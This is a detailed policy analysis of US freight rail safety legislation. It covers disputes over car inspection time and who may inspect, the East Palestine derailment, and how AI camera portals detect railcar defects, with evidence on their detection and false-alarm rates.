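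The inspection provisions have a better chance of returning than section 13 had. Democrats will control the House from January, and Larsen, who is in line to lead the transportation committee, wants to use the BUILD America 250 Act as the starting point for a new bill. Davis, who writes for the advocacy group Transportation for America, opposes that plan and notes that as many as a third of the committee's seats may change hands. The waiver bar looks more vulnerable than the Railway Safety Act because the amendment containing it passed by four votes, and Larsen voted against that amendment.

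## Why do supporters want a named inspector, and what do railroads answer?

Support for the inspection provisions extends well beyond the unions. The Senate bill has both Democratic and Republican sponsors, and the day before the House committee voted on the Railway Safety Act, a coalition letter from the conservative American Principles Project (2026) urged Congress to adopt it. The large railroads and a group of free-market organizations oppose it. The dispute is mostly about whether inspectors have enough time, training and independence to do the job properly, and artificial intelligence is a fairly small part of it.

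### How long an inspector gets

David Arouca, legislative director of the Transportation Communications Union, told a House rail subcommittee that a freight car has at least 90 inspection points on each side, including brake shoes, air hoses, couplers, wheel flanges and safety appliances (*Written Testimony of David Arouca*, 2024). He said that carmen cannot check them all in the time they get, so some look mainly for defects that could derail the train and others for defects that could injure a crew member.

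Arouca told Transportation Today that the union wants an average of at least three minutes per car, or 90 seconds per side, over a train of 50 to 100 cars. That works out at one inspection point per second, so even the union's standard assumes that a carman takes in a whole truck or coupler at a glance and notices what looks wrong. Having 90 inspection points makes the job large, but doesn't establish how long it should take. Arouca's testimony supports the three minutes with a union training video that contrasts a three-minute inspection with a one-minute one, but the video doesn't measure how many defects each would miss.

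Supporters of the 2026 bill often cite a much smaller number. Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Husted, Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan Railway Safety Act* (2026) states that Norfolk Southern "recommends only 30-seconds" for an inspection, without giving a source or specifying whether this means a car or one side of it. The figure has at least three possible origins:

- In November 2024 Norfolk Southern told employees to spend no more than a minute on each car, which is 30 seconds per side, as reported by Funk (2024), in *Norfolk Southern rule that railcars should be inspected*.
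- Company documents from 2019 allowed 30 seconds per car, but only for inbound cars. Outbound cars got two and a half minutes, down from at least three in 2014 to 2018, according to Stephens (2023), in *NTSB East Palestine hearing focuses on role of car inspection, wayside detectors*.
- A retired Norfolk Southern railroader said that inspectors who once had five to eight minutes per car now often had between 30 seconds and a minute, in The Wall Street Journal's *Hurry Up and Get It Done* (2023).

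The company's instruction and documents therefore support 30 seconds per side, but not 30 seconds for a whole departing car.

Norfolk Southern replied that one minute was already the industry standard, that it had no plans to discipline anyone for missing the target, and that it would use slow inspections to see where it needed more carmen. At a 2023 hearing of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates transport accidents, the board's chair read out a foreman's email calling for faster inspections and a scorecard of average times. A company executive then twice denied that any time limit existed, but a railroad can press people to hurry by setting a target without calling it a limit.

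The best numbers come from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA)'s *Freight Car Inspection Time Study* (2024), which covered all the Class I railroads. Carmen averaged 1 minute 38 seconds per car while FRA inspectors watched (1:44 in Arouca's testimony). Using 90 days of records from completed brake tests, FRA calculated that carmen averaged 44 seconds per car when no federal inspector was present.

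Arouca divides the 44 seconds into 22 per side and says a person can "barely physically walk" the length of a car in that time, FreightWaves reported. This assumes that one carman covers both sides. If two carmen walk the train together, one on each side, and the 44 seconds is elapsed time, each side gets the full 44 seconds. FRA noted the number of carmen on each job but didn't explain in its summary how that number affected the average. The remark about walking is also a little exaggerated, since someone walking at three miles per hour passes a 60-foot car in about 14 seconds, though loose stone and darkness would slow them down.

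The two FRA averages are not perfectly comparable either, because one comes from direct observation and the other from paperwork. But the field inspectors' comments support the same conclusion. One inspector watched a carman find about ten defects in 49 cars at Canadian Pacific Kansas City, and thought carmen there might find two or three in 24 hours when FRA was not present. FRA also saw employees test brakes from all-terrain vehicles, a practice it blamed on time pressure.

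The railroads' best answer is that extra minutes would not reveal the most dangerous defects, and Karl Alexy, then FRA's chief safety officer, partly agreed. He told Funk that even with much more time, a carman would struggle to find a cracked wheel or a bearing failing inside its seal. He also said the defects inspectors were missing did not seem to have "a huge impact" on safety nationally. But he was "very concerned" that carmen would miss defects if Norfolk Southern held them to one minute.

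Funk cites bent handrails as an example of the most commonly missed defects. The FRA study lists ineffective air brakes first, with 484 of the 1,863 defects it recorded, and attributes this category to brake shoes. One bad brake in a train of 100 cars rarely causes a derailment, but a person on foot can see a worn or missing shoe. More inspection time would therefore probably help inspectors find brake and ladder defects more than bearing defects.

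### Who does the inspecting

Supporters also argue that railroads are giving carmen's work to people with less training. A carman's apprenticeship takes 732 working days, according to Arouca, while a conductor working from Appendix D needs no such training. Jason Cox of the Brotherhood of Railway Carmen told the NTSB that train crews check 12 points on a car, while a carman checks 90 to 105, according to Transport Topics' *Union Rep Says Norfolk Southern Has Cut Back on Inspections*. Cox said the shorter inspection was meant as a stopgap to get a car safely to where someone could examine or repair it.

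FRA's administrator, Amit Bose, also wrote to the heads of the Class I railroads in September 2022 to express concern about their growing reliance on train crews and ask them to make sure that mechanical employees inspected the equipment.

Railroads have cut staff heavily, but the published figures do not count carmen separately. The Transportation Trades Department's *Rail Labor Urges Federal Regulations for Safer Freight Train Mechanical Inspections* (2024), a policy statement by a federation of transport unions, reports that the Class I railroads had cut the mechanical employees who inspect cars and locomotives by over 41 percent since 2015, while overtime in those departments rose 59 percent. That 41 percent figure includes locomotive workers and does not account for changes in traffic. The statement also cites federal data showing that Union Pacific's whole workforce fell from 51,537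 in February 2015 to 32,972 in February 2024. For carmen alone, Arouca gives only the number his union represents, about 10,000.

FRA's time study compares the different workers more directly. FRA inspectors checked 8,711 cars after railroad employees had inspected them, and counted those that still had defects. Some of these employees were utility employees, yard workers who assist train crews.

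| Who inspected the cars | Cars FRA checked | Share with defects | Average time per car with FRA present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmen and other mechanical employees | 5,537 | 14.4% | 1 min 38 s |
| Train crews | 2,393 | 16.6% | 2 min 16 s |
| Utility employees | 781 | 8.6% | 3 min 18 s |

FRA concluded that QMIs make better inspections and that railroads should use them for Class I brake tests. The table supports this only weakly. Crews took longer than carmen and left more defects, but the gap was about two percentage points. Utility employees had the best result, though FRA considered its data on them too limited to draw conclusions. The summary also doesn't show how many defects each group's trains had before inspection, so a careful inspector with a badly maintained train could look worse than a careless one with a good train. FRA warned that the ratios "do not represent performance".

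Among FRA's field inspectors, 86 percent considered brake tests by crews and utility employees less than adequate, while 54 percent thought mechanical employees did an adequate inspection. That favors the carmen, but nearly half of the inspectors did not rate even the carmen's work as adequate. FRA blamed much of the poor inspection on pressure and lack of time, so giving the work to a QMI would probably achieve little if the QMI still had 44 seconds.

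The Association of American Railroads, the railroads' trade group, answers the complaint about training in *Freight Rail Safety Inspections* by pointing out that employees must meet prescribed standards for any federally regulated task they perform. This is true, but it doesn't address the unions' complaint that the standard for a conductor's inspection is too low.

Some defects persist even after railroads find them. When FRA inspected Union Pacific's yard at North Platte, Nebraska, in July and August 2023, it found defects on almost 73 percent of departing locomotives and 20 percent of freight cars, about twice the national rates. According to the Transportation Trades Department, the railroad's director of locomotive maintenance said, "We haven't been able to get to them yet." That suggests the railroad knew about at least some of the defects but lacked the people to repair them, a shortage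 that another inspector's signature would not have fixed.

### Whether accidents have increased

If smaller staffs and shorter inspections had made trains much more dangerous, accident rates should show it. According to the Association of American Railroads (2026), 2025 was the safest year in the industry's history on several measures, with record lows in derailments and equipment-caused accidents. The Washington Examiner's *The Railway Safety Act would stand in the way of energy abundance* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, adds that the overall train accident rate has fallen 40 percent since 2005.

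Supporters cite figures for other years. Senator Cantwell wrote in one letter that the derailment rate rose 44 percent from 2018 to 2023, and in another that the accident rate rose 32 percent from 2013 to 2023. All of these figures could be correct, because a rate can fall for years after 2005, climb until 2023 and then drop sharply. The rail division of the machinists' union, which includes the Transportation Communications Union, said in a February 2026 press release that safety "continues to deteriorate" across the industry. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2025 results. The division cites increases in yard derailments and in derailments per million train miles, but the second measure can rise simply because railroads run longer trains. If a railroad moves the same cars in half as many trains and has the same number of derailments, its rate doubles.

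Accidents caused by equipment are the most relevant measure, and recent figures support the railroads' argument. That doesn't prove that short inspections are harmless. After the East Palestine derailment, the Class I railroads promised 1,000 more hot bearing detectors and lower alarm thresholds, which may have prevented accidents that hurried inspections would otherwise have allowed. In July 2024, Bose reported that safety had stagnated but declined to call the railroads' leaner operating model unsafe, according to Fortune (2024).

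### Pressure to release the train

Current and former employees told The Wall Street Journal that Norfolk Southern could penalize supervisors when trains that were ready to leave sat in the yard, and that workers who asked for stricter inspections could face discipline.

Arouca's testimony quotes a ProPublica investigation of a case in Savannah, Georgia. Two Norfolk Southern inspectors filed a federal complaint in 2019, alleging that a senior foreman repeatedly removed their bad-order tags, which mark a car as needing repair. They said the foreman had a quota of no more than ten tags a week. The foreman replied that the goal was 20, conceding that the yard had a target for bad orders, when the number ought to depend on how many cars are defective.

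The Transportation Trades Department makes the more serious allegation that BNSF managers told some workers to fabricate required inspection reports, but it names no witness and cites no document. FRA's evidence of pressure is stronger because it comes from people whose jobs don't depend on the railroads. In the time study, 51 percent of FRA inspectors had seen crews pressured or intimidated to rush brake tests. One described a call in which a manager accused carmen of delaying a train and claimed it had already passed its air test, although the carmen had not yet connected its hoses. In April 2024, FRA suspended a separate review of Union Pacific's safety culture after discovering that many employees had been coached on their answers.

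Norfolk Southern replies that employees must act on any problem they spot, by fixing it on site or pulling the car out for maintenance. That is the right policy, but the complaints are about what happens to employees who follow it.

The best justification for a named signature is that it could let the inspector refuse to release a train. If only the assigned inspector may sign and the train cannot lawfully leave without that signature, a manager in a hurry needs the inspector's agreement. A law could give carmen more time, or put more of them in yards, without requiring anyone to sign.

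Carmen already have a weaker version of this power in the bad-order tag, and the Savannah complaint shows how a manager might defeat it. A signature is harder to get around because a manager can pull off a tag but would have to forge a signature, though the manager could still press the inspector to sign. FRA noticed that carmen were more willing to reject cars while its inspectors were present, and that they wrote "FRA in track" on the tags. Some carmen asked the federal inspector to walk with them so that managers would take the defects seriously, even though they already had the authority to reject a car themselves.

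A sign-off rule would therefore need to protect the person who refuses to sign. Arouca recommends a confidential system for reporting close calls and says that the large railroads promised to join one but have enrolled only small groups of workers at two companies. Without such protection, a carman could be blamed for a bad train while the manager still had the same reasons to rush it out.

### Machines, jobs and motives

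Arouca denies in testimony that the carmen's union opposes technology, and objects instead to waivers that excuse a railroad from inspecting a component the new machine doesn't examine at all. Arouca also asks railroads to send portal images to carmen before a train reaches the yard, so that they know which cars to examine, and complains that most send the data to poorly staffed desks instead.

Legislators Larsen and Titus made a similar argument about track in a letter opposing a request from the Association of American Railroads. They quoted a report in which the NTSB found that automated track inspections miss some hazards that people detect, and said that railroads should not use them to "supplant an inspector physically examining a track". The board was not discussing freight cars, so its finding does not show that portals have the same weakness.

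The association gives two somewhat inconsistent answers. In its description of rail inspections, it presents technology as a supplement to the manual work that FRA requires. But after the House committee vote, it accused Congress of locking "yesterday's operating models into federal law", and its president called this hypocrisy in a bill that also creates a framework for autonomous trucks, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*. If cameras will only ever supplement inspectors, a law that keeps the inspectors takes little flexibility away from the railroads. The objection makes more sense if railroads hope to do fewer manual inspections as the machines improve, which is a legitimate aim but also what the carmen fear.

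Opponents accuse the unions of protecting jobs. Americans for Tax Reform's *Congress Should Reject the So-Called ‘Railway Safety Act’* calls the bill "a handout to union bosses" that would increase union dues. The Institute for Policy Innovation's *Coalition Letter on Railroad Safety Act* objected more mildly that the previous version "unduly favors organized labor".

The Transportation Trades Department wants QMIs to do all part 215 inspections and Class I brake tests and to repair defective cars immediately. It also wants carmen stationed at designated points. Each of these measures would create work for members of its affiliated unions, after years of job cuts, whether or not it made trains safer. The unions also have a reason to prefer a rule based on job titles to one based on results, which a machine or a well-trained conductor might one day meet.

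However, Arouca quotes colleagues at SMART-TD, a union that represents conductors, as comparing a conductor's knowledge of car inspection to an associate's degree and a carman's to a PhD. Those conductors would lose some work if Congress reserved inspections for carmen, though they may be glad to be rid of it. Their comparison is therefore not simply a case of a union claiming work for its own members.

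The railroads' interest is just as clear, and they have more money at stake. A longer inspection holds up a train and requires more staff. The railroads also set the time targets and keep the records anyone would need to judge them. At the NTSB hearing, the board's vice chair questioned whether the Association of American Railroads should both lobby for the industry and set its technical standards. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, so measurements by FRA and the NTSB deserve more weight than either side's statements.

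### The derailment at East Palestine

Norfolk Southern's train 32N derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, on February 3, 2023. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ-2023-1813* (2024) lists the probable cause as a failed roller bearing on the 23rd car, and the NTSB also attributed the derailment to that bearing, which had overheated. A roller bearing is a sealed, greased unit that lets the end of an axle turn while it carries the weight of the car. When one fails, friction heats it, and the heat can weaken the end of the axle until it breaks off. Three days after the derailment, officials had five tank cars of vinyl chloride vented and burned, which sent a black cloud over the town.

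Hot bearing detectors beside the track had measured the bearing throughout the trip. Nine earlier readings were 21 to 44°F above the air temperature, according to FRA. The next detector, about 20 miles before East Palestine, recorded 103°F above it. This reading went to a Norfolk Southern desk in Atlanta for analysis, but nobody stopped the train. The detector at East Palestine then recorded 253°F above the air temperature and sent the crew a critical alert. The train derailed shortly afterward.

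FRA found that the desk's procedures and staffing level may have contributed. At the NTSB hearing, bearing researcher Constantine Tarawneh said that detectors of this type usually find a bearing only when it is about to fail. Sensors mounted on the car can detect the vibration of a damaged bearing 50,000 to 100,000 miles earlier.

Cox thought that a carman could have identified the bearing in a thorough inspection, but other witnesses replied that bearings are sealed and that visual inspections rarely reveal problems in them. Arouca says that a failing bearing sometimes leaks or flings grease, or has a broken seal, and that carmen find bad bearings every day. Arouca doesn't estimate what share they find, and acknowledges that the NTSB did not determine whether a carman's inspection could have prevented the accident.

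The car's inspection history is also in dispute. Stephens reported from the hearing that carmen had not inspected the car, a covered hopper, when Norfolk Southern accepted the train at Madison, Illinois. The NTSB's final report conflicts with this, and Arouca places the last inspection in St. Louis, across the river from Madison. Arouca blames layoffs for the lack of carmen at yards farther along the route. Cox, however, told the board that Norfolk Southern had carmen at Toledo, Bellevue and Cleveland, but that the train stopped only to change crews.

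### Would a QMI's signature have prevented it?

A signature from a qualified mechanical inspector (QMI) probably would not have prevented the East Palestine derailment. The bearing's temperature was unremarkable until roughly the last 30 miles, long after the train had left the yard where a QMI would have signed. A careful inspector might have noticed leaking grease, if there was any, but requiring a signature would not have helped the inspector see a hidden defect. The record that the lapsed Rail Worker and Community Safety Act would have reserved for QMIs was also mainly about brakes.

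The accident supports a different kind of human check. A detector found the problem about 20 miles before the derailment, and its reading reached a person whose job was to interpret such data. Enough people monitoring those readings, with instructions to stop a train after a rise of that size, might have prevented the disaster. Supporters of human oversight could reasonably argue for putting qualified people in that job and giving them the power to stop trains, but the inspection provisions focus on people in yards.

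The unions also point out that FRA found defects on 25 percent of the 77 cars it examined after the derailment. (Arouca credits this figure to the NTSB.) The Transportation Trades Department considers it "extremely likely" that a full inspection by a QMI would have caught them. The department may be right, but those defects did not cause the derailment.

The railroads have good reason to complain that some of the proposed rules have little to do with the causes of the accident. Bearing failures are also rare. They caused 13 derailments in 2022, less than 1 percent of all accidents, according to an Association of American Railroads witness. The complaint is much weaker against the rest of the Railway Safety Act, which would require a hot bearing detector every 15 miles on average. Detectors are now about 25 miles apart.

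Free-market groups make the same complaint about the whole bill. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Keep Prescriptive Rail Mandates Out of Surface Transportation Legislation* (2026), a coalition letter from January, asked the leaders of the transportation committees to leave such rules out of the legislation. The institute's announcement, *Coalition urges Congress to reject freight rail regulation in transportation bill*, quotes the letter's central objection, that the mandates would raise costs "without clear evidence of improved safety outcomes". A free-market coalition wrote to legislators again in October 2026, according to Progressive Railroading's *Free market coalition authors letter against Railway Safety Act* (2026).

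The coalition is right that there is little evidence for longer inspections. FRA's study shows that carmen hurry and that many cars leave with defects, but not how many more defects carmen would find with another minute per car. The railroads also have not shown that 44 seconds is enough. A fairly cheap trial could answer both questions. Carmen would inspect similar trains at different speeds, and a second team would check every car for defects they missed.

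## How do camera portals inspect a moving train, and which defects can they see?

A 60-foot freight car moving at 60 miles per hour passes a fixed point in about seven-tenths of a second. An inspection portal can take roughly a thousand photographs of it in that time, some from underneath, where a carman walking beside the train can't easily look. How many real defects railroads find this way, and how many they miss, is much harder to establish. Railroads often publish the number of defects found but seldom the number missed. A Canadian test, probably the most informative one made public, mainly measured how well people could find defects by studying portal images in an office.

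### One train through a portal

Norfolk Southern opened its first portal at Leetonia, Ohio, in 2023. The railroad wrote the software, and the Georgia Tech Research Institute engineered the hardware. Georgia Tech's *Digital Inspection Portal Uses AI and Machine Vision to Examine Moving Trains* (2024) describes the hardware. As a train approaches, sensors measure its speed, and a computer calculates when each of 38 cameras should take a picture. Each camera points at one area of the train and fires only when a component of interest is in view. This limits the data, but a single train can still produce as much as 500 gigabytes.

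Another approach is to record continuous video. In 2008 the research subsidiary of the Association of American Railroads, now called MxV Rail, tested two early systems for inspecting ladders and handholds, one using continuous video and the other using triggered pictures (Robeda and Kalay, 2009, *Automated Safety Appliance Inspection System Evaluation*). Video captured fittings anywhere on the car but needed more storage than triggered pictures, which had to be timed exactly because different types of car have their ladders in different places.

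At 60 miles per hour a car moves about an inch in a thousandth of a second, so the exposures must be very short and the lights very bright. Georgia Tech compares the lights at Leetonia to those in sports stadiums. A tunnel-like structure keeps the lighting consistent along the train. Many portals use line-scan cameras, which capture one thin line at a time, and software assembles the lines into a picture.

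The system must then match each picture to a car. North American rail cars carry a passive radio tag on each side, which trackside readers use to identify the car, according to Progressive Railroading's *CPKC's new AEI technology targets fewer accidents, more efficiencies* (2025). *Next-Level Safety and Efficiency* (Luczak, 2025) reports that the portals Duos Technologies supplies to Canadian National (CN) use the tag data to synchronize their pictures. A mismatch could send a mechanic to the wrong car while the defective one stayed in the train.

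Next, computers run the pictures through trained models. Developers train these programs by giving them labeled examples, such as photographs of intact and broken springs, and adjusting them until their answers mostly match the labels. Pictures of defects are scarce, so developers often start with a model trained on other images and retrain it on a smaller railroad collection. This method, called transfer learning, works well when data is scarce, according to *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026), a survey of the research.

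Some models look for visible damage, such as a crack. Others look for a part that should be there, such as a bolt, and report it missing if they don't find it. These can raise a false alarm when snow, a shadow or an unfamiliar design keeps them from detecting a good part.

The model scores each possible defect. If a score passes a threshold, the system sends a desk an alert identifying the car and component. Norfolk Southern's alerts go to its "wayside health desk", where staff sort them by severity. John Fleps, the railroad's chief safety officer, told Luczak that 99 percent of the conditions the software finds are "very low level" and can wait until the car is next on a repair track.

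For the most serious conditions, which the railroad calls Tier 1, the desk tells the crew to stop the train safely and inspect the car from the ground. The crew photographs the part with a mobile app and sends the pictures back. If the defect is real, the crew may have to take the car at walking pace to a place where they can leave it. In milder cases the car may continue at reduced speed to the next repair location, or stay in the train until it is next scheduled to be switched.

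The severity of a defect often depends on how many parts have failed. On some cars, a plate with six bolts holds the coupler in place. CN treats one loose or missing bolt as a routine repair, but three missing bolts as a critical defect.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold determines how much evidence the software needs before it sends an alert. Lowering it catches more real defects but also produces more false alarms.

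Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every million wheels passing a portal are cracked. With a low threshold, the model might flag 95 of the cracked wheels along with 10,000 sound ones, so reviewers would look at more than 100 pictures for every cracked wheel they found. A higher threshold might cut the false alarms to 1,000, but the model would then miss 20 cracked wheels instead of five. Most alerts would be false at either threshold, even though the low one flags only about 1 percent of sound wheels, because sound wheels far outnumber cracked ones.

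A better model can reduce both missed defects and false alarms, but moving the threshold on the same model reduces one only by increasing the other. The right threshold depends on the defect. A missed wheel crack can derail a train, whereas a slightly worn brake shoe can usually wait for the next inspection, so it makes sense to accept many more false alarms about wheels. A reviewer at a desk can discard most of them before anyone stops a train. But reviewers who see only the pictures the software flagged can't catch the defects it missed.

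The confidence score also doesn't measure severity. A model may assign a very high score to a loose minor bolt and only a moderate score to a possible wheel crack, but the wheel should still get attention first.

Some systems also have thresholds for physical measurements, such as the clearance behind a handhold. In the 2008 test, a few false alarms occurred because developers had set these thresholds wrongly or the software had not rounded a measurement properly. Those errors were easy to correct.

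Counts of train stops are hard to interpret without knowing the thresholds that trigger them. Norfolk Southern's *Driving safety and innovation* reports 31.1 percent fewer stops prompted by wayside detectors in 2025, while the detectors inspected 4.2 percent more axles. The cars may have been in better condition, the detectors may have raised fewer false alarms, or the railroad may have become less willing to stop a train.

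### The portals in service and who reviews their alerts

| Railroad | Portals | Image capture | Who reviews the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norfolk Southern | 10 at the end of 2025 | 38 cameras at Leetonia; about 1,000 images per car; up to 70 mph | Experts at the wayside health desk |
| CN | 7 in July 2025 | Line-scan cameras; average of 224 megapixels per car | Qualified railcar mechanics |
| Canadian Pacific Kansas City (CPKC) | Several | More than 35 cameras at Maple Creek, Saskatchewan; up to 72 images per car; about 60 mph | Certified car inspectors in an office |
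| CSX | At least 3 | 40 to 50 mph at its third portal | Back-office staff |

Norfolk Southern has built its portals more slowly than it planned. In January 2024 it expected to have as many as a dozen by the end of that year, but it had seven by July 2025 and 10 at the end of 2025. It has identified sites for 20. The railroad had 75 detection models in mid-2025. It wants each car on its network to pass a portal every 1,000 miles, which is also the interval for a Class IA brake test, though Fleps did not connect the two. Fleps hopes a portal will eventually be able to inspect an arriving train completely.

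In late 2025 the railroad added a separate wheel inspection system near Chicago. Its six cameras take about 55 pictures of each wheel on trains moving at up to 70 miles per hour, according to *NS adds a wheel-detection system to its safety-enhancing technologies arsenal* (Stagl, 2026). Each picture can show only part of a turning wheel, so the system needs a series to cover the whole rim.

CSX began using Duos portals in 2019. Its third, at Walthourville, Georgia, inspects up to 20 trains a day, according to Luczak in *CSX Launches Train Inspection Portal No. 3*. Computers at the track process the pictures, and only those that show defects go to the back office, according to *CSX says deployment of train inspection technology going smoothly*.

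The reviewers' qualifications are clearest in Canada. CN's reviewers are railcar mechanics, and CPKC's hold the same certification as inspectors in the yard. Norfolk Southern calls its reviewers experts but doesn't say whether they are carmen. The difference would matter under a provision like section 13 of the lapsed Rail Worker and Community Safety Act, because an expert in image analysis might well not meet the definition of a qualified mechanical inspector.

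Both CN and Norfolk Southern describe their portals as an addition to manual inspection. But under an exemption from Transport Canada, the national regulator, CN's mechanics use the pictures to remotely inspect some trains that pass through Winnipeg on their way to eastern Canada. Workers at the terminal still test the air brakes and make the repairs the mechanics identify.

CN's vice president for safety, Mark Grubbs, told Luczak that in this trial the mechanics look for defects themselves instead of relying on the portal's algorithms. This is hard to reconcile with CN's testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, reproduced by openparliament.ca, that algorithms and artificial intelligence had done "an excellent job" in a portal test in the Winnipeg area. CN may have run more than one test or changed its method. If Grubbs is right, good results from the current trial would support remote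 inspection by mechanics but show much less about the software.

American regulators have shown interest. FRA head David Fink visited Duos in March 2026 to see its inspection technology, Progressive Railroading reported. After resistance during the Biden administration, CPKC executives were encouraged by their discussions with the agency about new inspection methods, according to Trains' *CPKC says FRA is open to automated and streamlined track and train*.

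### Visible and invisible defects

In a study that MxV Rail (2004) described, researchers tried to work out which inspection tasks suit a camera. They examined inspection manuals and videos and visited a rail yard in Champaign, Illinois, and a repair shop in nearby Decatur. A camera can still record only the surfaces that face it.

The table lists 11 defects under the freight car, safety appliance and brake rules. No single test has covered all of them, and several of the brake entries are based only on how the equipment works.

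| Defect | Can a camera show it? | Can another sensor detect it? | Does finding it require touch, sound, movement or an applied brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipped wheel tread (part 215) | Yes, if the damage faces a camera | Yes, a wheel impact detector | Movement, to bring the whole tread into view |
| Crack inside a wheel rim (215) | No, until it reaches the surface | Ultrasonic equipment, still largely in development | Sound, in some methods |
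| Failing roller bearing (215) | Rarely; leaked grease may be a clue | Yes, heat and acoustic detectors | Movement, and often sound |
| Cracked coupler knuckle (215) | Yes, on an exposed surface | Not usually | No |
| Cracked center sill, the main beam under a car (215) | Yes, from below | Not usually | No |
| Broken truck spring (215) | Yes, in the outer row | A truck performance detector may register the effect | No |
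| Missing or bent ladder rung (231) | Yes | Not usually | No, though a loose rung may need touch |
| Hand brake that does not hold (231) | Only visible damage | Not usually | An applied hand brake |
| Missing brake shoe (232) | Often, though other parts can hide it | Wheel-temperature detectors may reveal weak braking | No |
| Piston travel out of range (232) | Not while the brake is released | Wheel-temperature detectors may reveal weak braking | An applied brake |
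| Leaking air hose (232) | Only visible damage, such as a cut | An air-flow gauge, for the train as a whole | Air pressure, and often sound or touch |

The clearest advantage of portals is their view underneath the car. To see the brake rigging (the rods and levers that press the brake shoes against the wheels) well, an inspector has to bend down or crawl under the car, which is impractical to do for every car in a train. An under-track camera photographs the rigging each time a car passes. Inspecting a train in motion also helps with some parts, such as the draft gear, which absorbs shocks behind the coupler and can behave differently under load than when the train is standing in a yard.

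A train passing a portal at track speed normally has its brakes released, which limits the brake test. The pictures can show that a brake shoe is present, but not whether the piston will move the right distance when the engineer reduces the air pressure, or whether the brake will release properly afterward.

Wheels are harder to inspect with cameras. *Machine-Learning-Based Diagnostic Framework for Passive Ultrasonic Detection of Railway Wheel Defects* (2026) notes that machine vision is limited to defects visible on the surface and can be affected by dirt and weather. The paper builds on a method in which a hammer strikes a stationary wheel and a sensor records the ultrasonic vibration. How quickly the vibration dies away helps distinguish cracked wheels from healthy ones. This method could detect damage that cameras can't show, but the train would have to stop for the test.

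Microphones already help find damaged bearings. ENSCO, which operates the government's rail test center in Colorado, explained in 2025 that acoustic detectors can pick up the abnormal sounds of damaged bearing surfaces. These sounds can reveal the damage before a hot-bearing detector registers any heat.

Any defect in the table that a camera can't show would count against a portal under the Titus amendment's bar on waivers.

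### Published tests

The 2008 test of ladders and handholds produced the highest published detection rates. Researchers removed, bent and obstructed fittings on a few cars in a 50-car coal train, then ran the train past the cameras at 15, 25 and 35 miles per hour. One supplier's system found a defect in 149 of 150 chances, or 99.3 percent. The other, tested on a different day, found one in 166 of 168, or 98.8 percent.

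These rates are less impressive than they look because the test covered very few examples of damage. The 150 chances came from 30 passes by the same five defects, and the 168 came from 28 passes by the same six. The test did show that the systems gave consistent results at different speeds. Robeda and Kalay also reported an "equally high" rate of false positives, mostly because the software failed to find a sound handhold, ladder rung or uncoupling lever and reported it missing. A system that wrongly reports many good ladders as defective will find nearly all the bad ones too, so its detection rate alone is weak evidence that it can tell them apart.

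The Canadian test used real defects on many more cars. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Machine Vision-Based Railcar Inspection Technology* (De Blois, Adikary, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared office inspections of CPKC's portal images with field inspections of the same 12 trains, which had 1,958 cars in total. The researchers visited the yard at Moose Jaw, Saskatchewan, four times and took part in the field inspections. They looked for 13 types of defect, including cracked couplers and sills, bent brake beams, faulty hand brakes, and broken or chipped wheels.

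| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Real defects detected | 163 |
| Real defects missed | 70 |
| False alarms | 187 |

The 163 detections are 70 percent of the 233 known defects (recall) and 47 percent of the 350 reports (precision). The other 187 reports were false alarms, about 10 for every 100 cars.

More than half of the false alarms were about wheels and came from the first two quarters of the study, when cautious inspectors flagged shadows and grease as possible damage. De Blois and colleagues write that false alarms fell significantly as the inspectors gained experience, but they do not give the later rate.

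De Blois and colleagues describe the 70 percent figure as the share of known defects that were visible in the images. On that reading, it measures the cameras, and no inspector or software could have found the other 30 percent from the images. They add that the office inspectors' own recall was lower, but don't give the number. The false alarms came from what those inspectors reported, so they reflect the inspectors' performance as well.

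The field inspection is also an imperfect standard of truth. If a yard inspector overlooked a real defect that the portal had photographed, the portal's detection could count as a false alarm. FRA's time study showed that yard inspectors in the United States do overlook defects. The researchers' presence at Moose Jaw probably reduced the problem.

The Canadian paper is still better evidence than anything the American railroads have released, although three of its six authors work for CPKC. The other three work for the National Research Council of Canada, which led the evaluation. The project did not assess whether office inspection is as safe as field inspection. That would require a third, more thorough inspection of every car to find out how many defects each method misses.

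In a smaller test at the same portal, researchers used wire, magnets and silicone to imitate eight cracks and breaks on two cars, then sent the cars past the cameras (Rana, 2023, *Enhancing the Safety and Reliability of Canadian Railways*). Six were visible in the pictures, and the inspector on duty reported two of those, a cracked coupler and a cracked yoke (the frame that connects the coupler to the draft gear).

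Two out of eight is a low score, but Rana rightly warns that the sample is too small for firm conclusions. Some of the fake defects were also unrealistic, since a wire around a spring does not make it sag as a real break would. The two defects that were not visible may have slipped or fallen off during a journey of more than 200 miles.

### The railroads' own figures

Norfolk Southern, CN and CSX appear to have published no detection or false-alarm rates for their portals. Norfolk Southern has released the most detailed counts. It identified and handled more than 25,000 mechanical defects in 2024, including 85 in Tier 1. Its cameras found 53 damaged, broken or cracked wheels in 2025. In early 2025 it announced what it called the first autonomous detection of a hairline crack in a wheel.

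These finds are valuable, especially the wheels. Norfolk Southern's *Introducing the Wheel Integrity System* reports that the railroad's new wheel cameras also found a supplier's casting flaw, which led to an industry recall and seven confirmed defects across North America. But a count of successes doesn't show how many cracked wheels the cameras missed or how many sound ones they flagged. The railroad says its models have "very high accuracy levels" and "very low false indicators" but gives neither rate.

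The railroad's safety gains are also hard to attribute to the portals. Fleps told Luczak that its main line accident rate fell by about 60 percent from 2022 to 2024 and that portals had played a role. But the first portal opened only in 2023, and the railroad made many other changes after East Palestine. Derailments from mechanical causes are a more relevant measure, and they fell by only 7 percent in 2025, when the railroad went from seven portals to 10. A one-year change in such rare events could easily be chance.

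CPKC estimates that wayside systems, including cameras, identify about 80 percent of the mechanical defects on its cars. The estimate covers only defects that someone found. It also counts defects identified by bearing and wheel sensors, so it does not measure how well the cameras work.

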